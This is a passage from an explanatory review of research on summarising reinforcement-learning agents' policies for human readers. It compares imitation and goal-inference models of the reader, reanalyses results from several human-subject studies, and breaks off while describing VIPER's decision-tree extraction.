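Daw and colleagues explain this with two systems. One plans by working through what each action leads to, so it responds at once when the food loses its appeal. The other, which is "model-free", stores a value for each action, learned from past rewards, with no record of what the reward was. The system whose estimate is less uncertain controls the choice. Planning makes better use of limited experience, but each further step ahead adds error.

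This theory is a poor reason to expect readers to imitate the agent. The stored values come from rewards the animal has received, and the reader of a summary receives none. Habit also takes over only after long practice, while a summary has perhaps 12 or 24 examples. If the theory applied to readers at all, it would predict that they infer the goal from a short summary, unless planning was too difficult to be reliable.

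*The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* (2014) describes an experiment by Horner and Whiten in which three- and four-year-olds copied every action of a demonstrator, including the unnecessary ones. Chimpanzees given the same task left out the unnecessary actions when they could see how the object worked.

However, copying can itself depend on an inference about the demonstrator's reasons. *What's Special about Human Imitation?* (2016) recounts a study by Gergely, Bekkering and Király in which 14-month-olds saw an adult switch on a light with her forehead. The infants used their own foreheads when her hands had been free, but used their hands when she had wrapped herself in a cloth.

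Some studies of observers compare the two strategies directly. The results of *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* (2017) favoured inverse reinforcement learning over imitation. *A Neuro-computational Account of Arbitration between Choice Imitation and Goal Emulation* (2020) reports two brain-imaging studies, the second a preregistered replication of the first, in which people used both strategies. They relied more on inferring the other person's goal when that strategy's predictions were reliable. A year earlier, Lage and colleagues had similarly guessed that people would find it harder to infer a reward in the HIV simulator because its dynamics are harder to understand.

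Imitation and goal inference may also be less distinct than they are in the simulations. *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation* (2020) argues that seeing someone choose an option works like a reward for that option. Imitators would then assign a kind of value to options without inferring the other person's goal.

Learning from others also differs from predicting what they will do. A child may copy a pointless action to please an adult without having any view about what the adult will do next. This research shows that people can both imitate and infer goals, but not which they do when they use a summary to predict an agent's behaviour.

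### What 147 readers did

Lage and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They used the HIV simulator and the grid but left out Pac-Man, because people already have expectations about that game. For the same reason, they disguised the names of the disease, the drugs and the measurements.

Each participant saw one agent's summary, chosen for either an imitator or an IRL reader. In the HIV simulator, the summary showed 12 patient states as bar charts with the agent's treatment written above them. In the grid, it showed the whole map with 24 of the agent's actions marked, mostly with arrows. After a quiz on the instructions and three practice predictions, participants predicted the agent's action in nine new states, with the summary still in view. They received $1.50, plus up to $1 depending on performance.

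Afterwards, the participants described how they made their predictions. One member of the research team classified each description as imitation, goal inference or neither, and another checked the classifications.

In the HIV simulator, 78% of people described imitating the agent and only one person described inferring its goal. In the grid, 15% described imitation and 27% described goal inference. The table compares people's accuracy with that of the simulated readers on the same nine states.

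| World and summary | People | Simulated imitator | Simulated IRL reader | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV, IL summary | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| HIV, IRL summary | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| Grid, IL summary | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grid, IRL summary | 0.37 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The HIV result fits the idea of matching. Most people said they imitated, and people did significantly better with the summary made for imitators (p < 0.001), getting about one more answer right out of nine. Based on the test statistic, a randomly chosen viewer of the IL summary would outscore a randomly chosen viewer of the IRL summary about 75% of the time, counting ties as half.

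In the grid, the type of summary made no significant difference to people's accuracy (p = 0.24). Lage and colleagues found no difference even among people who described goal inference, whereas the simulated IRL reader's accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.22 when it received the IL summary. This counts against the possibility that the summaries had opposite effects on two groups and the effects cancelled out. Such cancelling could occur if 46% of readers were as accurate as the simulated IRL reader and the rest were as accurate as the simulated imitator, since average accuracy would then be 0.52 with either summary.

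The participants' descriptions suggest why. In 16 of the 20 descriptions that the study classifies as goal inference, participants mentioned the blue squares, and several noted that the agent stops there. Some of these participants had seen the IL summary and others the IRL summary. A reader who believes that the agent is heading for the nearest blue square can work out its route from the map. The simulated reader does not assume a destination and must estimate a weight for each of five colours, which is hard to do from separate single moves. People who expect an agent to have a destination may therefore need less information from a summary than maximum-entropy IRL does.

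Participants who described goal inference had an average accuracy of 0.66, compared with 0.27 for those who described imitation. This does not show that goal inference caused the better predictions, because the study did not assign the strategies. A participant who studied the map carefully would be more likely both to notice the blue squares and to answer correctly. The overall averages also imply that the other 55 people, most of whom gave vague descriptions, had an average accuracy of about 0.27, roughly the same as those who described imitation.

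### Checking the counts

The paper gives two different participant counts for the grid. The method section lists 36 people with the IL summary and 39 with the IRL summary, which together with the 72 in the HIV simulator makes 147. The statistical test in the results uses grid groups of 36 and 37, with no explanation for the two missing people.

Judging by the p-value, the test probably included all 75 people, and the p-value that the paper calls two-tailed is probably one-tailed. With groups of 36 and 39, the reported test statistic would give a two-tailed p of about 0.49 and a one-tailed p of 0.24. With groups of 36 and 37, the two-tailed p would be roughly 0.7. Neither correction changes the conclusion, since the grid result is not significant either way and the HIV result stays below 0.001 with a two-tailed test.

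The shares of each strategy are also slightly uncertain. The appendix, which lists every description with its classification, marks 54 of the 72 HIV descriptions as imitation, which is 75% instead of 78%. It marks 14 of the 75 grid descriptions as imitation, or 19%, but the accuracy comparison uses only 11.

How Lage and colleagues classified the descriptions matters more than these small differences. They counted "I compared to the options given" as imitation but "I tried to compare what was used" as neither strategy. In the grid, they counted one person who went by "the surrounding arrows" as an imitator, but not another who looked at "the arrows around the boxes". They left 41 of the 75 grid descriptions unclassified, so a more generous reading could change which strategy seems more common. The second researcher checked the first one's classification instead of classifying the descriptions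 independently, so there is no measure of how far two people would agree.

### What the comparison can establish

Each world had one summary of each type and one set of nine test states. The p-values account for differences between people, but they do not show whether another pair of summaries would give the same result. Lage and colleagues also chose the summaries and test states to show the effect of matching. In the HIV simulator, the simulated imitator lost 0.34 in accuracy on the nine test states when it received the IRL summary, compared with 0.13 over all unseen states. If people imitate in a similar way, their loss over all states would probably also be smaller than the 0.12 in the experiment.

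The HIV summaries differed in layout too. The IL summary showed 12 separate states, each with its own outline, and the IRL summary showed sequences of three. An imitator might do better with the IL summary because separate states are more varied, or because the layout leads readers to look for the closest match. A random selection of 12 states in the same layout would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the human study did not include one. Comparison with a random selection matters because Johns and colleagues had found that a fixed sequence of teaching images did no better than random images.

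The display may also have influenced which strategy people used. In the grid, the IRL summary drew the agent's moves as coloured paths, which makes it easier to see where the agent is going. The appendix lists 10 descriptions by viewers of the IL summary as imitation and 8 as goal inference, compared with 4 and 12 for viewers of the IRL summary. With so few descriptions, the difference could be due to chance (p is about 0.09 by Fisher's exact test). If the effect is real, the maker of a summary can encourage the kind of reasoning that the summary is designed for.

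The HIV result also depends on what the participants knew. One of them was unsure whether a high bar was good or bad. Someone who doesn't know that cannot work out what the treatment is trying to achieve, and can only look for a similar patient. A doctor who understood the measurements might well infer a goal. Lage and colleagues suggest that familiarity with the domain affects which strategy people use, but they did not vary familiarity within a domain. Their experiment therefore gives no reason to choose imitation-based summaries for clinicians.

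### People compare other features than the models do

Even with a matched summary, people were much less accurate than the simulated readers. Lage and colleagues attribute this partly to limits on what people can keep track of and partly to the features they used. The instructions for the grid stated that the agent navigates only by colour, but some participants still explained its behaviour by position, for example as an attempt to reach the centre of the screen.

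Of the 14 descriptions of imitation in the grid, four mention cells of the same colour, three the most frequent action for a colour, three the general direction of the arrows and four the surrounding cells. The last two groups rely on position. The simulated imitator does not use position, so it treats two distant cells as identical if they have the same colours around them, and may treat two adjacent cells as very different.

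Copying from adjacent cells is reasonable because agents in neighbouring cells often head for the same target. Lage and colleagues suggest that such habits may explain why people did better in the grid than the mismatched simulated readers, whose accuracies were 0.11 and 0.22.

In the HIV simulator, many people compared the shapes of the bar charts. Most descriptions mention only general similarity, but ten refer to the relative heights of the bars and two to their absolute sizes. An invented example with three measurements shows how much the choice between relative and absolute size can matter.

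| | Measurements | Agent's treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 4, 8, 4 | drug A |
| Example 2 | 3, 3, 3 | drug B |
| New patient | 2, 4, 2 | ? |

Given the same summary, an imitator who compares the numbers finds example 2 much closer, at a distance of 1.7 against 4.9, and predicts drug B, while one who compares shapes sees the same peak as in example 1 and predicts drug A. The algorithm that extracts an IL summary measures similarity in only one of these ways, so it can choose examples that mislead readers who use the other. A similar problem arose for IRL in Huang's driving simulations, where readers overlooked a feature of the car's reward.

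### Rules, routines and guesses about what makes sense

Some of the HIV descriptions that count as imitation describe rules. One person chose both drugs if the bars formed a curve, because most of the examples with both drugs seemed to. Another had worked out which treatment went with a short last bar. These readers had generalised from the examples, which exemplar theory says people do not need to do, but they had not inferred a goal.

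Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) build a prediction method on this third possibility in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*. They argue that people often see others as following a routine, such as waiting for a green light and then crossing, without considering what those others want. Their method, ROTE, uses a language model to write many short computer programs that could explain an agent's moves. It then uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to the programs that fit the moves best, and predicts the next move from the weighted programs.

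To compare ROTE with people, Jha and colleagues asked ten participants to act out ten routines in a grid world. Another 25 people watched 20 steps of this behaviour and predicted the next five actions. On average, ROTE predicted the next action about as accurately as these observers. It was better at predicting some repetitive patterns, such as "move up if possible, otherwise down". People were better at predicting a clockwise patrol and tasks with a clear goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

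People can be about as accurate as the programs without reasoning the same way, and the differences between tasks suggest that they reasoned differently at least some of the time. Jha and colleagues say further research is needed to find out whether the programs correspond to how people think about others. Their participants also predicted how a continuous sequence would go on, which is in some ways easier than predicting an action in a separate state from a few examples.

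Other recent work supports goal inference in some settings. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), people could watch another agent before acting themselves. A model that infers the agent's aims and weighs up the drawbacks of watching correlated with people's behaviour (0.83) about as strongly as two halves of the participants correlated with each other (0.8). Models without such inference fitted poorly. People watched slightly longer than the model predicted, perhaps in case the agent's last move was a mistake. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) studies what human observers infer about how a reinforcement learning agent learns, rather than what they expect a trained agent to do next.

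A reader may also make little use of the summary. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reviews evidence that people base their first estimates of an AI agent's behaviour on their own abilities, and that first impressions can bias their view of it. About ten of the unclassified descriptions in Lage and colleagues' grid fit this pattern. In these, participants refer to the move that seemed most logical or effective, or made the most sense, and say little about what the agent had done in the summary. A different summary would help such readers little, and their predictions would be least reliable where the agent's behaviour makes no sense to them.

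## How can a summary be fitted to the way its reader reasons?

Even with a summary made for their way of reasoning, the people in Lage and colleagues' experiment predicted far fewer actions correctly than the programs did. One response is to keep assuming that readers infer a reward, but to allow for errors in their inference. Sandy Huang, David Held, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan had tried this two years earlier in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (2017), using the simulated self-driving car. They tested their models of the reader on each other and also showed the car's drives to people.

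### Inferring a reward approximately

Let w be a candidate set of reward weights and w* the car's actual weights. The reader starts with a probability P(w) for each candidate and updates it by Bayes' rule after seeing the drives ξ₁ to ξₙ:

P(w | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(w) · P(ξ₁ | w) · … · P(ξₙ | w)

The models differ only in P(ξ | w), which is how likely the reader thinks drive ξ would be if the car had weights w. For an exact reader, it is 1 if no drive is better than ξ under w, and 0 otherwise.

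An approximate reader compares ξ with ξ_w, the best drive under w, and allows for some distance d between them. The distance can affect the candidate in two ways:

- *Deterministic:* P(ξ | w) = 0 if d exceeds a tolerance τ, and 1 otherwise.
- *Probabilistic:* P(ξ | w) ∝ exp(−λd), where λ sets how fast the probability falls. No candidate ever drops out.

There are also three ways to measure the distance:

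- *Reward:* d = w·φ(ξ_w) − w·φ(ξ), where φ lists a drive's feature totals. This is the return that the car gave up, judged by w.
- *Path:* d = (1/T) Σ ‖s_t(ξ_w) − s_t(ξ)‖, the average distance between the car's states in the two drives over T time steps.
- *Strategy:* d = 0 if both drives use the same strategy, and infinity if they do not.

Two rules and three distances make six combinations, but both rules eliminate the same candidates with the strategy distance, so there are five distinct models.

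The distances give conflicting results on the six-cell grid. Suppose a reader sees the detour from the top right and knows that white cells have a weight of −1. The path distances below are in cells, averaged over the five moments of the detour. An agent that has left the grid counts as standing at the exit.

| Weight of grey | Route the reader would expect | Reward distance | Path distance | Same strategy? |
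|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | through the grey cell | 1.5 | 0.77 | no |
| −2.9 | through the grey cell | 0.1 | 0.77 | no |
| −5 | detour | 0 | 0 | yes |

An exact reader rejects the first two candidates. A probabilistic reader who compares rewards, with λ = 1, multiplies the probability of −2.9 by 0.90 and that of −1.5 by 0.22, so −2.9 remains almost as plausible as before. A reader who compares paths treats the two candidates alike because both predict the same route.

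The probabilistic reward-based model turns out to be maximum-entropy IRL, which Lage and colleagues later used for reconstruction. Substituting the reward distance gives

exp(−λd) = exp(λ w·φ(ξ)) / exp(λ w·φ(ξ_w))

For a given w, the denominator is the same for every drive, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. Each drive's probability is therefore proportional to exp(λ × return).

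The equivalence depends on that scaling, which Huang's team left out of their experiments after finding that it made little difference. In principle it can matter, because weights of zero make all drives equally good. Every drive then has a distance of zero from the best one, so without scaling, no drive would ever be evidence against those weights.

### Choosing drives for an approximate reader

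To build a sequence, the algorithm tries each driving situation and picks the one that most raises the probability the reader assigns to w*. It repeats this until it has ten examples or no further example helps.

*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* describes this greedy choice as near-optimal for deterministic readers who start with no preference among the candidates. For these readers, each drive eliminates a fixed set of candidates, so choosing drives is a coverage problem, and the greedy choice eliminates at least 63% as many candidates as the best set of the same size. This guarantee doesn't extend to the reader's confidence in the right candidate. Suppose there are 99 wrong candidates and some set of ten drives would eliminate them all. Ten greedily chosen drives would then eliminate at least 63. That could leave 36, in which case the reader would give the right candidate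 a probability of 1/37, or 2.7%.

Huang's team also had to choose values for τ and λ. If the tolerance is too large, the reader learns from hardly any drive, and if it is too small, one drive is enough. The team expected people to benefit from several examples, so they tried powers of ten from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵ and kept the value that produced the largest number of distinct examples, provided that the sequence raised the probability of w* by at least 0.1 after the first drive. They did not fit these values to how people learn, so a model's poor result could be due to its tolerance instead of its distance measure.

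### What people learned from the drives

The simulator contained 21,216 situations. The self-driving car always started in the middle lane, while its goal and the other vehicle's lane, distance and speed varied. In three kinds of situation, the car had to choose a strategy: whether to merge ahead of the other vehicle or behind it, whether to follow a vehicle in front or pass it, and whether to speed up for a tailgater or change lanes. In the remaining situations, it could reach its goal without interacting with the other vehicle. Its weights allowed it to drive fairly close to other vehicles.

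On Mechanical Turk, 191 people each watched a sequence chosen for the exact model or for one of the five approximate ones. Excluding those who failed an attention check left 161. In each of six new situations, participants saw four possible drives and picked the one that best matched the car's style. They rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and the rating counted as negative if they chose wrong.

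The deterministic path-based model had the highest average score. The path-based models as a group did best and the reward-based models did worst, but the effect of the distance measure was marginal (p = 0.07), and whether the rule was deterministic or probabilistic had no significant effect. The reward-based group includes maximum-entropy IRL, so these results are weak evidence against Lage and colleagues' assumption about how readers reason from their IRL summaries.

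Huang's team suggest that people keep considering a candidate if the drive it predicts looks like the one they saw, even if the two differ in reward. Comparing drives by strategy may be too coarse, because a car that merges just behind another makes a different impression from one that leaves plenty of room. The deterministic rule may have a slight advantage because it is easier to remember which candidates are still possible than to track many probabilities. The study did not separately test these after-the-fact explanations.

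People who saw the sequence for the best model scored significantly higher than those who saw the single drive chosen for the exact reader (p = 0.025). But the team had picked this model as the best of five after seeing the scores, and a simple correction for five comparisons would raise the p-value to about 0.13. The advantage did not seem to come from showing more drives, since the number of examples barely correlated with performance across the models (r = 0.03).

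A follow-up compared the sequence chosen by the best model with a sequence of eight drives in random situations. To avoid using an unusually informative or uninformative random sequence, the team generated 1,000 and used the one of median informativeness. The model's sequence did better, but not significantly (p = 0.23).

The team then noticed that people did well on strategies they had seen. Those who had seen the car merge ahead of another vehicle, but never behind one, tended to expect that it would always merge ahead. They did worse on a test of merging behind than people who had seen neither. People's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the number of examples they had seen of the right strategy, with the number counted as negative if they had seen only the opposite one.

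A reader who copies the only merge shown would make this mistake. The paper mentions direct imitation as one possible explanation. Another is that people first predict the strategy, which requires an example of each strategy, and then work out the details from the reward.

The team therefore added a bonus to the objective for every strategy that the sequence includes:

P(w* | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) + c × (number of strategies shown)

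The bonus applies only once no further drive would noticeably raise the probability of w*, so the algorithm first chooses drives for reward inference and then adds drives that show missing strategies. When several drives would show a missing strategy, it picks the one most informative to the assumed reader.

The team tested this on 53 more people, not counting those excluded. The best model with coverage scored highest and did significantly better than random drives (p = 0.049), whereas random drives with coverage did not (p = 0.159). The overall effect of coverage is less certain than the paper suggests. It reports F(1, 107) = 1.82 with p = 0.07, but that F-value corresponds to a p of about 0.18. A t-value of 1.82 would give 0.07, so 1.82 is probably a mislabelled t-value. Either way, the evidence is modest, and the paper notes that its p-values are not corrected for multiple tests. The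 2019 journal version, *Enabling robots to communicate their objectives*, proposed a stronger model of the reader based on these findings.

### Starting with easier examples

SCOT shows the few decisions that reveal the most about the reward. Those decisions lie close to the point where the agent would have acted differently, so they may also be the hardest to interpret. In *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021) surround SCOT's demonstrations with easier ones. They measure difficulty by the area of possible weights that a demonstration leaves open. A demonstration that leaves a smaller area reveals more and, they assume, takes more effort to understand.

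One of their worlds has a robot that delivers packages and loses reward for every move and for entering mud. It offers 25,600 possible demonstrations. The method works as follows:

1. Run SCOT to get the most informative demonstrations.
2. Sort all the others into groups by area, and draw candidates from every second group, so that successive examples differ clearly in difficulty.
3. From each set of candidates, choose the one that looks most like its neighbour in the sequence. If several are equally similar, choose the one with the least clutter, such as mud that does not affect the route.
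4. Show the result from easiest to hardest.

Step 3 is meant to show the reader what caused a change in behaviour. If a new patch of mud appears and everything else stays the same, the reader can attribute the new detour to the mud.

The same measure can grade test questions by difficulty. If many weights lead to the right path, a reader can predict it with only a rough idea of the reward. Results from two experiments with 162 people matched these grades, with participants finding the best path in 89% of the easy tests, 68% of the medium ones and 36% of the hard ones.

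The measure was less successful as a guide to teaching. In the first experiment, 54 people saw two or three demonstrations per world, either SCOT's or the same number with medium or low information. Those who saw SCOT's got 61% of the tests right, compared with 65% for medium and 67% for low information. The differences were not significant, but SCOT showed no sign of the advantage it has with simulated readers. People also rated SCOT's demonstrations as the least informative.

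In the second experiment, 108 people saw five demonstrations per world. Ordering them from easy to hard gave almost the same results as ordering them from hard to easy. On the hard tests, people who saw only hard demonstrations did better than those who progressed from easy to hard (46% against 34%, p = 0.05). Lee and colleagues suspect that some participants were imitating the demonstrations, since people did best on tests that resembled them. The visual choices in step 3 had a clearer effect, raising the success rate on hard tests to 45%, compared with 31% for sequences that the researchers had deliberately made cluttered and varied. The presentation of the examples may therefore matter as much as their theoretical information content.

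### Showing what the reader does not expect

The area measure assumes that the reader compares each demonstration with many small variations on it. SCOT compares the demonstration with the paths the robot would have taken if it had made one different move and then followed its usual policy. Some of these alternatives make no sense under any reward, such as driving round a patch of mud and then through it later. People are more likely to compare the robot's path with the one they expected.

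Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose demonstrations to fit the way the reader reasons. Suppose each move reduces the delivery robot's reward by 1 and a patch of mud reduces it by 3. In the first demonstration, the robot makes two extra moves to avoid some mud, so the reader learns that mud reduces the reward by at least as much as two moves. The reader may now think that the robot would avoid mud however long the detour. In a good second demonstration, the robot drives through the mud because a detour would take four extra moves.

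In the notation of feature counts, the reader compares the agent's policy π with π′, the policy that would be optimal if the reader's current guess were right. From the starting state s, this gives

w·(μ_π(s) − μ_π′(s)) ≥ 0

Here the robot enters one patch of mud and saves four moves, so the difference is (1, −4), with mud listed first. The weight of mud is therefore no lower than four times the weight of a move. Together, the two demonstrations show that entering a patch of mud is at least as bad as making two moves and at most as bad as making four.

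The algorithm cannot observe the reader's guess, so it samples weights that fit everything shown so far. For each possible demonstration, it works out the path a reader would expect under each sampled set of weights, and converts the differences between the expected and demonstrated paths into inequalities. It then shows the demonstration that most shrinks the region of possible weights, updates the region, and repeats until nothing more can be learned.

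An experiment with 216 people compared this method with the older one based on single changed moves. For half of each group, the demonstrations also introduced the features gradually, for example the penalty for mud before the reward for a recharging station. Everyone saw the same number of demonstrations. The figures are the shares of tests in which people found the best path.

| Basis for choosing demonstrations | Features introduced gradually? | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests |
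|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single changed moves | no | 91% | 39% | 67% |
| Single changed moves | yes | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| Reader's expectations | no | 75% | 42% | 63% |
| Reader's expectations | yes | 91% | 45% | 68% |

Across the groups with and without gradual introduction, demonstrations based on the reader's expectations raised the score on hard tests from 37% to 44% and lowered it on easy tests from 90% to 83%. Both differences were significant, but the overall scores did not differ significantly. People also found these demonstrations more tiring. In the table, the loss on easy tests appears to come entirely from the group that was shown all the features at once. Surprising examples may work better after the reader has learned the basics, although the last row's lead on hard tests and overall was not significant.

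Moumita Choudhury, Shuwa Miura and Shlomo Zilberstein instead measure surprise by probability in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization*, published in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025*. They assume the reader uses Bayesian IRL, in which the probability P(a | s, R) of action a in state s under reward R is proportional to exp(αQ_R(s, a)).

The method samples n rewards R₁, …, Rₙ that the reader might believe in after the demonstrations so far. It then scores an action by comparing its probability under the true reward R* with its average probability under those beliefs:

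score(s, a) = P(a | s, R*) / [(1/n) Σᵢ P(a | s, Rᵢ)]

A score of 1 means that the reader learns nothing new from the action. The method treats the score as a reward and plans a path to maximise the total over a fixed number of steps, rather than simply collecting the highest-scoring decisions.

Suppose the agent in the six-cell grid has weights of −1 for white and −5 for grey, and the reader thinks that −1.5 for grey is just as likely. With α = 1, and counting only the two sensible actions in each cell, the scores are:

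| Decision | Probability if grey is −5 | Probability if grey is −1.5 | Reader's average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top right: down | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 1.66 |
| Bottom middle: left | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 |

The method prefers the top right, as SCOT does and ranking by importance does not.

Dividing the probabilities can lead the method to show an action that the agent hardly ever takes, although a summary should convey what the agent normally does. For example, an action with a probability of 2% under the true reward and 0.2% under the reader's beliefs scores 10, while one with 98% and 50% scores less than 2. Whether the method selects such rare actions in practice probably depends on α, since a high value makes poor actions very unlikely.

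Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the method on a small grid with three goals of different value. With the method, the simulated reader's beliefs about the goals ended up closer to the truth than after ordinary demonstrations by the agent. Choudhury and colleagues left comparing it with other machine-teaching methods and testing it on people to future work.

### Adjusting to the reader's answers

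These methods estimate what a reader believes from what the reader has seen. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) checks more directly, by turning the summary into a lesson with tests. After a few demonstrations on one topic, such as the cost of mud, the reader predicts the robot's path in a new map. If the answer is wrong, the system shows the correct path and a simpler demonstration of the missing point, then tests the reader again. It moves on only when the reader gets an answer right.

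An exact model of the reader cannot handle such answers. If someone has seen the robot avoid mud and then predicts that it will drive through mud, there may be no weights consistent with both. The system therefore uses a *particle filter*, a set of candidate weights that each have a probability. Each demonstration or answer defines an inequality. Candidates that satisfy it keep the same relative probabilities, while those that violate it lose more probability the further they are from the boundary. This resembles the probabilistic rule in the driving study. If a reader's answers conflict too strongly with the current estimate, the filter restarts.

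The experiment measured *regret*, the difference in return between the robot's path and the one the reader predicted. It compared three groups of 68 people, who had the same median number of demonstrations and tests:

| Teaching | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.42 |
| Demonstrations, tests and corrections | 0.29 |
| The same, with extra demonstrations and tests after mistakes | 0.24 |

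The full system reduced regret by 43% compared with demonstrations alone (p = 0.027). Most of the improvement came in the harder of the two worlds, where a robot had to decide whether a skateboard was worth fetching. The groups did not differ in how well they thought they understood the robot, so self-reports alone would not have revealed the effect.

The result does not show how much the model of the reader contributed. The middle group, which got tests and corrections but no extra help after mistakes, already had about 70% of the reduction, and it did not differ significantly from either of the other groups. Practice alone may explain much of the benefit, because the lessons used the same kind of question as the final test. A group that received randomly chosen extra examples after each mistake would have helped to separate the effect of the model from that of practice.

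*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025), a follow-up study, used the same lessons to test another idea from the classroom. It showed one group of participants a wrong path that had been a common mistake in Lee and colleagues' experiment, and asked them to explain and correct it. A second group predicted paths and explained their reasoning, and a third only predicted them. A summary can likewise address a misunderstanding directly, by showing something the agent would not do and labelling it as a mistake.

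The study had 39 participants and confirmed none of its six hypotheses. The groups who explained or corrected paths improved slightly between a test on the same day and one a day or so later, while the control group got worse. Narayan takes this as a sign of better retention, but the differences were far from significant (p = 0.59 for correct answers and 0.23 for regret). Nine people did not return for the second test, including five of the 13 who had only explained their answers.

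### Inferring a policy instead of a reward

All these methods adapt to a reader's beliefs but assume that those beliefs are about a reward. Peizhu Qian and Vaibhav Unhelkar dropped this assumption in *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents* (2022). According to Choudhury and colleagues, their technique personalises the summary, using Bayesian inference over policies to choose its states and actions.

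The corridor of nine cells, with the dock in cell 5, illustrates the use of such inference. Suppose the reader considers three policies: always go right, head for cell 5, and head for cell 8. The decision "right in cell 4" fits all three, while "left in cell 6" fits only the second. An imitator might infer the first policy, and a reader looking for a goal might infer either of the others. A list of policies can therefore include the typical mistakes of both kinds of reader, and a good summary rules out both kinds of mistake.

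The list can also contain policies that an IRL reader cannot reconstruct, like that of the inconsistent agent in the six-cell grid.

The drawback is that someone has to draw up the list. The six-cell grid alone has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible policies, because the agent chooses among four actions in each of five cells. Choudhury and colleagues point out that the list must include the true policy and that computation grows in proportion to the list's length. The same applies to methods that choose among a fixed set of rewards, including the one in the driving study. In a large game, the list could include only a tiny fraction of the possible policies, and its maker would have to guess which mistakes readers are likely to make.

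### When nobody knows how the reader reasons

Research on teaching IRL learners usually assumes that the teacher knows the learner's model. *Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners* assumes this even with several learners at once. The maker of a policy summary often doesn't know how the reader reasons, but could try to find out, choose examples that suit several kinds of reader, or let the reader decide what to see.

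A well-chosen question can show whether a reader imitates the examples or infers a goal from them. In the corridor, the summary's maker could show only "right in cell 4" and ask what the robot does in cell 8. A reader who copies the nearest example would answer "right", while one who thinks the robot wants to reach the dock would answer "left". If both kinds of reader are equally likely at first and each gives its typical answer 80% of the time, two independent answers of the same type raise the maker's confidence in that type from 50% to 94%.

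However, a wrong belief can look like a different way of reasoning. A reader who infers a goal but thinks it is cell 9 also answers "right". The system of Lee and colleagues has the opposite problem, because it treats every wrong answer as a mistake about the reward, even if the reader was imitating. Distinguishing these explanations would require questions that readers would answer differently under each one, or asking readers for their reasons.

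Two of the studies collected reasons, but only sorted them afterwards. Narayan classified 25 people by the type of explanation they gave most often. Fifteen reasoned about costs and trade-offs, as in IRL, and only two mainly copied earlier examples. The first group tended to do better on the tests, but the other groups had only one to four members each. People who understand a policy may also simply be better at explaining its trade-offs.

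A reader may also change approach. Among 15 people who commented more than once in the 2021 experiments, Lee and colleagues found that eight kept to one style and four changed, while the coders disagreed about the other three. They proposed detecting a reader's current style and adapting the teaching to it, but their later system adapts only to the reader's beliefs about the reward. Neither that work nor Narayan's study tests whether switching between IL and IRL examples helps.

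**Hedging.** If the maker can estimate the share pⱼ of readers who reason according to each model Mⱼ, the original objective extends naturally to

maximise Σⱼ pⱼ · ρ(π̂(T, Mⱼ), π*)

This requires only a simulated reader of each kind, and Lage and colleagues found in simulation that some summaries still work when the reader reasons differently from the way the summary was designed for. A simpler method is to choose decisions for one reader first and use any remaining space for the other. In the corridor, SCOT needs only one decision, say "right in cell 4". If the algorithm then fills a second place with the decision that leaves an imitator with the fewest errors, instead of a random one, it chooses "left" in cell 6 or 7. The imitator then makes no errors, and the IRL reader does no worse than before.

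The driving study's coverage bonus follows the same order and is the closest these researchers came to trying a hedge on people. They first chose drives for a reader who infers a reward, then added drives showing the missing strategies that an imitator would need. The combination narrowly outperformed random drives, but this did not test hedging directly because the researchers did not check whether the extra drives helped imitators in particular.

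Readers who can ask for examples do not have to reason the way the summary's maker assumes. Lee and colleagues report that Qian and Unhelkar let people request specific demonstrations, and that mixing requested examples with ones chosen by the AI led to the best performance and the highest ratings. *ASQ-IT* (2023) goes further and lets users describe the kind of behaviour they want to see. People with no training in formal logic could use it, and it was more useful than a static explanation in a task that involved finding an agent's faults.

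Neither result shows that requests compensate for a summary built on the wrong model of the reader, since that would require comparing people who reason in different ways. Some examples the reader did not ask for may also be worth keeping, because an imitator who has seen only "right in cell 4" may feel sure that the robot also goes right in cell 8, and so have no reason to ask about it.

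## What changes when the summary is itself a compact model?

When a summary consists of examples, its maker has to guess how the reader will generalise from them. A surrogate model removes this guess because it gives an action for every state. In the nine-cell corridor, the robot goes left if it is to the right of the dock, and otherwise it goes right. Anyone who can apply this one rule can predict every move, whether they would have imitated the examples or inferred a goal from them.

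Of the 34 works on surrogate policies that Saulières lists, 17 use decision trees and nine use graphs, and the others include programs and sets of rules. A recovered reward function can also serve as a compact description, but the reader has to plan with it to get actions.

### Growing a tree from the agent's answers

A decision tree is a series of yes-no questions about the state, and each path through them ends in a leaf that names an action. The simplest way to build one is to record the agent and fit a tree to its decisions. But the recording contains only states that the agent reaches, so one mistake can take the tree into a state it was not trained on, where it will probably make another.

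Suppose the tree is wrong in 1% of the states on the agent's path, and an episode lasts 100 steps. If the tree always recovers, it makes about one mistake per episode. If every move after the first mistake is also wrong, it makes about 37.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, address this with an algorithm called VIPER. It extends DAgger, an imitation algorithm from 2011, and repeats four steps:

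1. Run the latest tree and record the states it reaches. In the first round, run the agent instead.
2. Label each state with the action the agent would take there, and add these pairs to the ones from earlier rounds.
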